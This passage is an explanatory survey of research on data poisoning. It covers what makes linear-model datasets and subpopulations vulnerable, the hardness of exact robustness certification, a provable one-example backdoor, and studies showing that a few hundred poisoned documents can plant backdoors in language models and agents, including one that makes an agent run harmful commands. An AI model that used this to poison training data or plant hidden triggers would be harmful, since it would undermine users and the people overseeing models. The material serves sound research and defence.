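Suya and colleagues tested this more directly by changing a dataset to see whether its vulnerability changed too. They let the attacker use pixel values above the normal maximum of 1 on MNIST 1–7, but kept the clean images the same, so only Size changed. When they raised the limit to 10, Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.02 and the increase in error from poisoning grew from 2.4 to 15.6 points. Such images would be invalid in practice, but the experiment is good evidence that the size of the constraint set affects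 vulnerability independently of class separation. Even with the higher limit, poisoning did about half as much damage as on Enron, where the classes are much less separate.

Separability was harder to test. Suya and colleagues replaced images far from the boundary with repeated copies of images close to it. At the strongest setting, Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55 and the increase in error grew to 8.1 points. But Sep/Size also fell by about half, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of separability.

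The measures may also explain why filtering training data can help. Suya and colleagues protected Enron with a filter that removes examples too far from the centre of their class, either overall or along the line between the two class centres. The poisoned error fell from 34.8% to 28.8%, while the clean error rose slightly, from 2.9% to 3.2%. Sep/Size rose from 0.01 to 0.11, but Sep/SD stayed at 1.18. The filter made the poison less extreme without moving the classes apart, which may be why much of the damage remained. On MNIST 1–7, where the classes are already well separated, the same kind of filter cut the increase in error caused by poisoning from 7.7 points to 1.0 at ε = 10%, though it doubled the clean error to 2.4%.

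Better features could improve separability instead. Suya (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Poisoning Attacks?*, presents this as a possible way to achieve the group's overriding goal of greater robustness. The group trained image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used the networks to turn pictures of trucks and ships into features for a linear classifier. Deeper networks and longer training gave higher values of both ratios and smaller increases in error. The correlation between each ratio and the increase in error was −0.98, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

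That test was somewhat favourable because the networks had already been trained on trucks and ships. When Suya and colleagues left those classes out, the correlation was −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. The overall pattern was similar, and longer training was still associated with less damage. Both versions of the test assume that nobody has poisoned the image network itself, so the victim needs a trustworthy source of features.

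The measures also worked less well when the type of model changed. In one comparison, a deep network on CIFAR-10 scored higher on both ratios than a simple network on MNIST, but poisoning raised its error by 13.7 points, compared with 9.6 for the simple network. The ratios may therefore help compare datasets under similar models, but they are not a general measure of how safe a dataset is.

### The difficulty of an exact answer

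The surest way to tell whether a dataset is safe would be to compute the worst attack on it. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that a related problem is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case of it in time polynomial in the size of the data.

Gupta and colleagues consider an attacker who changes labels in the training data to alter the classification of one test input. They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test input the label the attacker wants. Their proof that this number is hard to compute starts from a known hard problem, finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. They turn the points and links into training examples,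 so that finding the fewest label changes would also solve the network problem.

This result shows that restricting the victim to linear models is not enough to make exact answers easy to compute. It does not prove that the problem studied by Suya and colleagues is equally hard, because their attacker adds examples and tries to raise the error over all inputs. The definition also requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and ordinary training might not find it.

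Gupta and colleagues therefore compute a range. For the lower limit, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the test input with the desired label, train a classifier and count how many of the original labels it gets wrong. On a census dataset with 80,136 training examples, the limits for a single test input averaged about 87 and 2,542 label changes.

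In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact maximum damage that poisoning could do to small linear models. They wrote the poisoning, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it fully finds the worst attack and proves that no permitted attack could do more damage. Their attacker changes or replaces existing examples, and each result holds only for one set of starting weights and one order of the training data. The method takes far more computing than approximate ones, and MNIST 1–7 is a much larger problem than those Sosnin and colleagues set out to solve.

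## Why some groups and goals are easier to attack

Within the same dataset, an attacker may need a few dozen poisoned examples to cause errors on one group of inputs and several hundred for another. When Jagielski and colleagues introduced the subpopulation attack, they flipped labels at random and reduced accuracy on some groups in the Adult dataset by up to 44 percentage points more than on others. Rose and colleagues looked for the same pattern using stronger attacks and far more groups, and tried to work out what makes a group easy to attack.

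### Measuring difficulty

For each group, they measured

difficulty = poisoned examples needed / clean training examples

An attack succeeds once the model trained on the poisoned data misclassifies at least half of the group. If that takes 70 poisoned examples and the clean training set has 2,000, the difficulty is 3.5%. Early experiments required errors on the whole group, but the amount of poison needed often depended on a few outliers. Requiring only half better reflects the group in general. The study leaves out groups that the clean model already gets at least half wrong, because attacking them takes no poison.

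Nobody knows the smallest number of poisoned examples that would work, so each figure is the lowest found in several attempts. Rose and colleagues built target models with different error rates on the group and ran the model-targeted attack on each. They then ran it again with the induced model as the new target. Finally, they tried the KKT attack, but it never succeeded with fewer examples. The choice of target mattered much more. For one group, the attack needed 87 poisoned examples with a target that fitted the clean data well and 647 with one that fitted it worse.

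The measure ignores errors outside the group, so an attack can count as a success even if it badly reduces the model's accuracy on other data. A real subpopulation attacker would want to avoid that damage.

### Edges and centres

To see how the boundary moves, Rose and colleagues generated 1,430 artificial datasets, each with two features and two clouds of points, one per class. They varied the distance between the clouds and the fraction of points with random labels. They then divided each dataset into 16 clusters and treated the class −1 points in each cluster as a group. Across all the datasets, 12,317 groups needed an actual attack.

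Most groups were easy to attack when the clouds overlapped or many labels were random. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* includes an extreme case in which all the labels are random. The dataset has 1,037 points in class −1 and 963 in class +1, and the clean model puts them all in class −1. No boundary fits such data much better than another, so a little poison can determine where the boundary goes. In a poorly separated dataset that the 2023 paper illustrates, the hardest attack shown has a difficulty of only 3.5%.

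Difficulty varied much more when the clean model was accurate. In a well-separated dataset, the four attacks shown range from just over 5% to just under 36%. Much of this variation depends on where the group lies. A straight boundary can tilt to cut off a group at the edge of a cloud of points and leave most other points on the correct side. It cannot cut off a group in the middle without also cutting off everything on one side of that group. Attacking one central group took more than 800 poisoned examples.

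### Extra loss on clean data

Distance from the boundary does not fully explain how hard a group is to attack. In the well-separated dataset, two groups of similar size lie about equally far from the boundary, and the clean model classifies both perfectly, but attacking one takes half as many poisoned examples as attacking the other.

Rose and colleagues compared the difficulty of attacking each group with four of its properties. Difficulty did not correlate strongly with the group's size, the clean model's accuracy on it or the clean model's loss on it. It did correlate strongly with the extra loss on clean data, relative to the clean model, of a target model that misclassifies at least half of the group. They used the lowest extra loss among the targets they had found.

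Extra loss works better because it accounts for the points outside the group. If some model can misclassify the group and still fit the other points, the group is easy to attack.

The correlation between extra loss and attack difficulty arises partly because the attack used to measure difficulty converges faster when the extra loss is small. That probably isn't the only reason, because the lower bound for a given target, which applies to every attack, also tends to rise with the extra loss. But computing the extra loss requires first finding a good target model, and the result does not show in everyday terms which groups are at risk.

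### Groups of people in Adult

For a more realistic test, Rose and colleagues formed groups from the Adult census data using up to three categories, such as occupation, sex and education, and kept only the low earners in each group. This gave 4,338 groups, of which 2,736 needed an attack.

Attacking the group of people who had never married required 1,490 poisoned examples, equal to 9.5% of the clean training set, while attacking divorced craft-repair workers required 281, or 1.8%. The clean model classified both groups perfectly. The never-married group is presumably much larger, so size could explain some of the difference between these two. Across all the groups, however, difficulty again had no strong correlation with size, but it did correlate strongly with extra loss.

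Part of the variation comes from people who match the group's description but are high earners. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* calls their share the group's "ambient positivity". Among selected groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, those with higher ambient positivity tended to be easier to attack. Suppose 100 people fit a description and the clean model labels them all low earners. If 30 are high earners, flipping all 100 predictions causes 70 new errors but corrects 30, a net increase of 40. If only 10 are high earners, the net increase is 80. The model the attacker wants to produce therefore fits the clean data better when more of the people who fit the description are high earners.

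Difficulty still varied widely even among groups of similar size with perfect clean accuracy and ambient positivity between 0.2 and 0.3. For women in clerical jobs, the difficulty was 7% if the census listed them as "not in family" but only 2% if it listed them as "unmarried". Rose and colleagues found no general rule for predicting from people's characteristics which groups are easy to attack.

All these experiments used SVMs, and each group contained only one label. Every attack on Adult therefore tried to get low earners classified as high earners, and the pattern could differ for attacks in the other direction. The 2022 article used only the model-targeted attack. The 2023 paper also tried KKT, but KKT never did better, so all the final figures come from the model-targeted attack. A better attack might change which groups appear hardest to attack.

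### Neural networks and single inputs

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024), which Rose co-authored, extended the question to neural networks. Its attacker flips labels within the group instead of adding examples. Larger models generally lost more accuracy on the attacked group. When the attacker flipped two-thirds of the labels in a group of 314 internet comments, accuracy on the group fell by 2 percentage points in a very small language model and by 82 in a larger one. On a toy dataset, the attack barely moved the boundary of a logistic regression model.

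A plausible reason is that a flexible model can change its predictions for one group without changing them for the group's neighbours, so the extra loss is small. But the smallest groups were hard to poison in models of every size. Group size may have mattered more here than in the SVM study because larger groups had more labels flipped.

Single inputs also vary greatly in how easy they are to attack. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 100 photographs of planes from CIFAR-10, trying to make a neural network put each one into each of the nine wrong classes. The attacker could make imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images. Over eight trials of each combination of photograph and wrong class, the attack succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but 58.67% of the combinations succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded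 less than 40% of the time.

To predict which images were vulnerable, Xu and colleagues trained the network on clean data 100 times and recorded how consistently it classified each image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 most consistently classified planes and 93.83% on the 50 least consistently classified. The fully trained network's confidence in an image was not a useful predictor of its vulnerability, and neither was clean accuracy on a group in the SVM study.

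Comparing the two extremes overstates the predictor's strength. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of the same attack was only −0.14. It also gave inconsistent results on TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes.

### A backdoor from one example

A backdoor largely avoids the conflict with clean data that makes some groups hard to attack. Clean data contains essentially no inputs with the trigger, so a model can misclassify all such inputs with little or no extra loss.

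Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough for a linear classifier. The attacker does not need to see the clean data, but must know the training method and some general limits. These are the number of clean examples, n, the greatest length of any of them, R, and the largest score the model can give, B. Length here means distance from the point where every feature is zero. The classifier has no constant b, and training minimises

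½‖w‖² + C × total hinge loss

The attacker picks a random direction and adds one example of length r in that direction, labelled +1. The trigger is B times that example, added to an input. With many features, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every clean example. If τ is an upper limit on how closely any of them lines up with it (the absolute cosine of the angle), the backdoor works for every clean input provided that

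r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

The condition comes from how the examples combine to form the weights. If the poisoned example scored below 1 after training, it would add Cr² to its own score, and the clean examples could subtract at most CnτRr. When r meets the condition, the difference is more than 1, so the score cannot be below 1. Adding the trigger then raises any input's score by at least B. No clean input scores below −B, so every input with the trigger scores at least zero and is classified as +1.

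The guarantee can require an extreme example. With n = 1,000, R = 1, τ = 0.1 and C = 1, r must be about 100, or 100 times the length of the longest clean example. Many constraint sets would exclude an example that long, and Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether it could get past an outlier filter. Shorter examples often worked in their experiments. On a spam dataset, neither the poisoned example nor the trigger was longer than the longest clean example.

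The condition is much weaker if the attacker knows a direction in which the clean data are always zero, such as a pixel that is always black. Then r only has to exceed 1/√C, which is 1 in the same example. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the backdoor then leaves predictions on clean data unchanged, because the poison affects only the weight on that direction.

The regularisation determines whether one example is still enough as the dataset grows. The formula above sums the loss over the training examples, whereas Evans's group averages it, which is equivalent to setting C = 1/(λN) for N examples. The attacker therefore needs at least λN/r² copies of an example in an unused direction to raise its score to 1. With λ = 0.09, N = 13,000 and r = 10, that is 12 copies, and doubling the dataset doubles the number. This calculation is an inference from the proof, and Peinemann and colleagues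 do not report it.

### The number of examples in language models

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models to test whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of that text or a fixed number of documents to plant a backdoor. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

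Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack models of every size they tested, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model but 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

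These results are consistent with the finding that indiscriminate attacks on linear models can need thousands of examples. Those attacks have to outweigh the clean data, but a backdoor adds almost no loss on clean data, so adding more of it may not raise the number of poisoned examples needed by much. This explanation is inferred from the theory for linear models, which does not cover language models, and it does not explain why the number stayed so constant. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by clean text.

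The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In fine-tuning experiments on an AI agent, *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the training data, but fewer than 750 examples never produced a working backdoor.

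Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed that a backdoor that makes an agent carry out a harmful command can survive such training even when all the later data are clean. When poison made up 0.1% of the initial training text, the most effective version of the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts for the smallest model and 92.7% for the largest. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the difference came from model size, not the amount of poison.

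Evans also co-authored a study of language models with researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Santa Barbara. *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that attackers can poison code-suggestion models into suggesting insecure code even when developers screen the training data.
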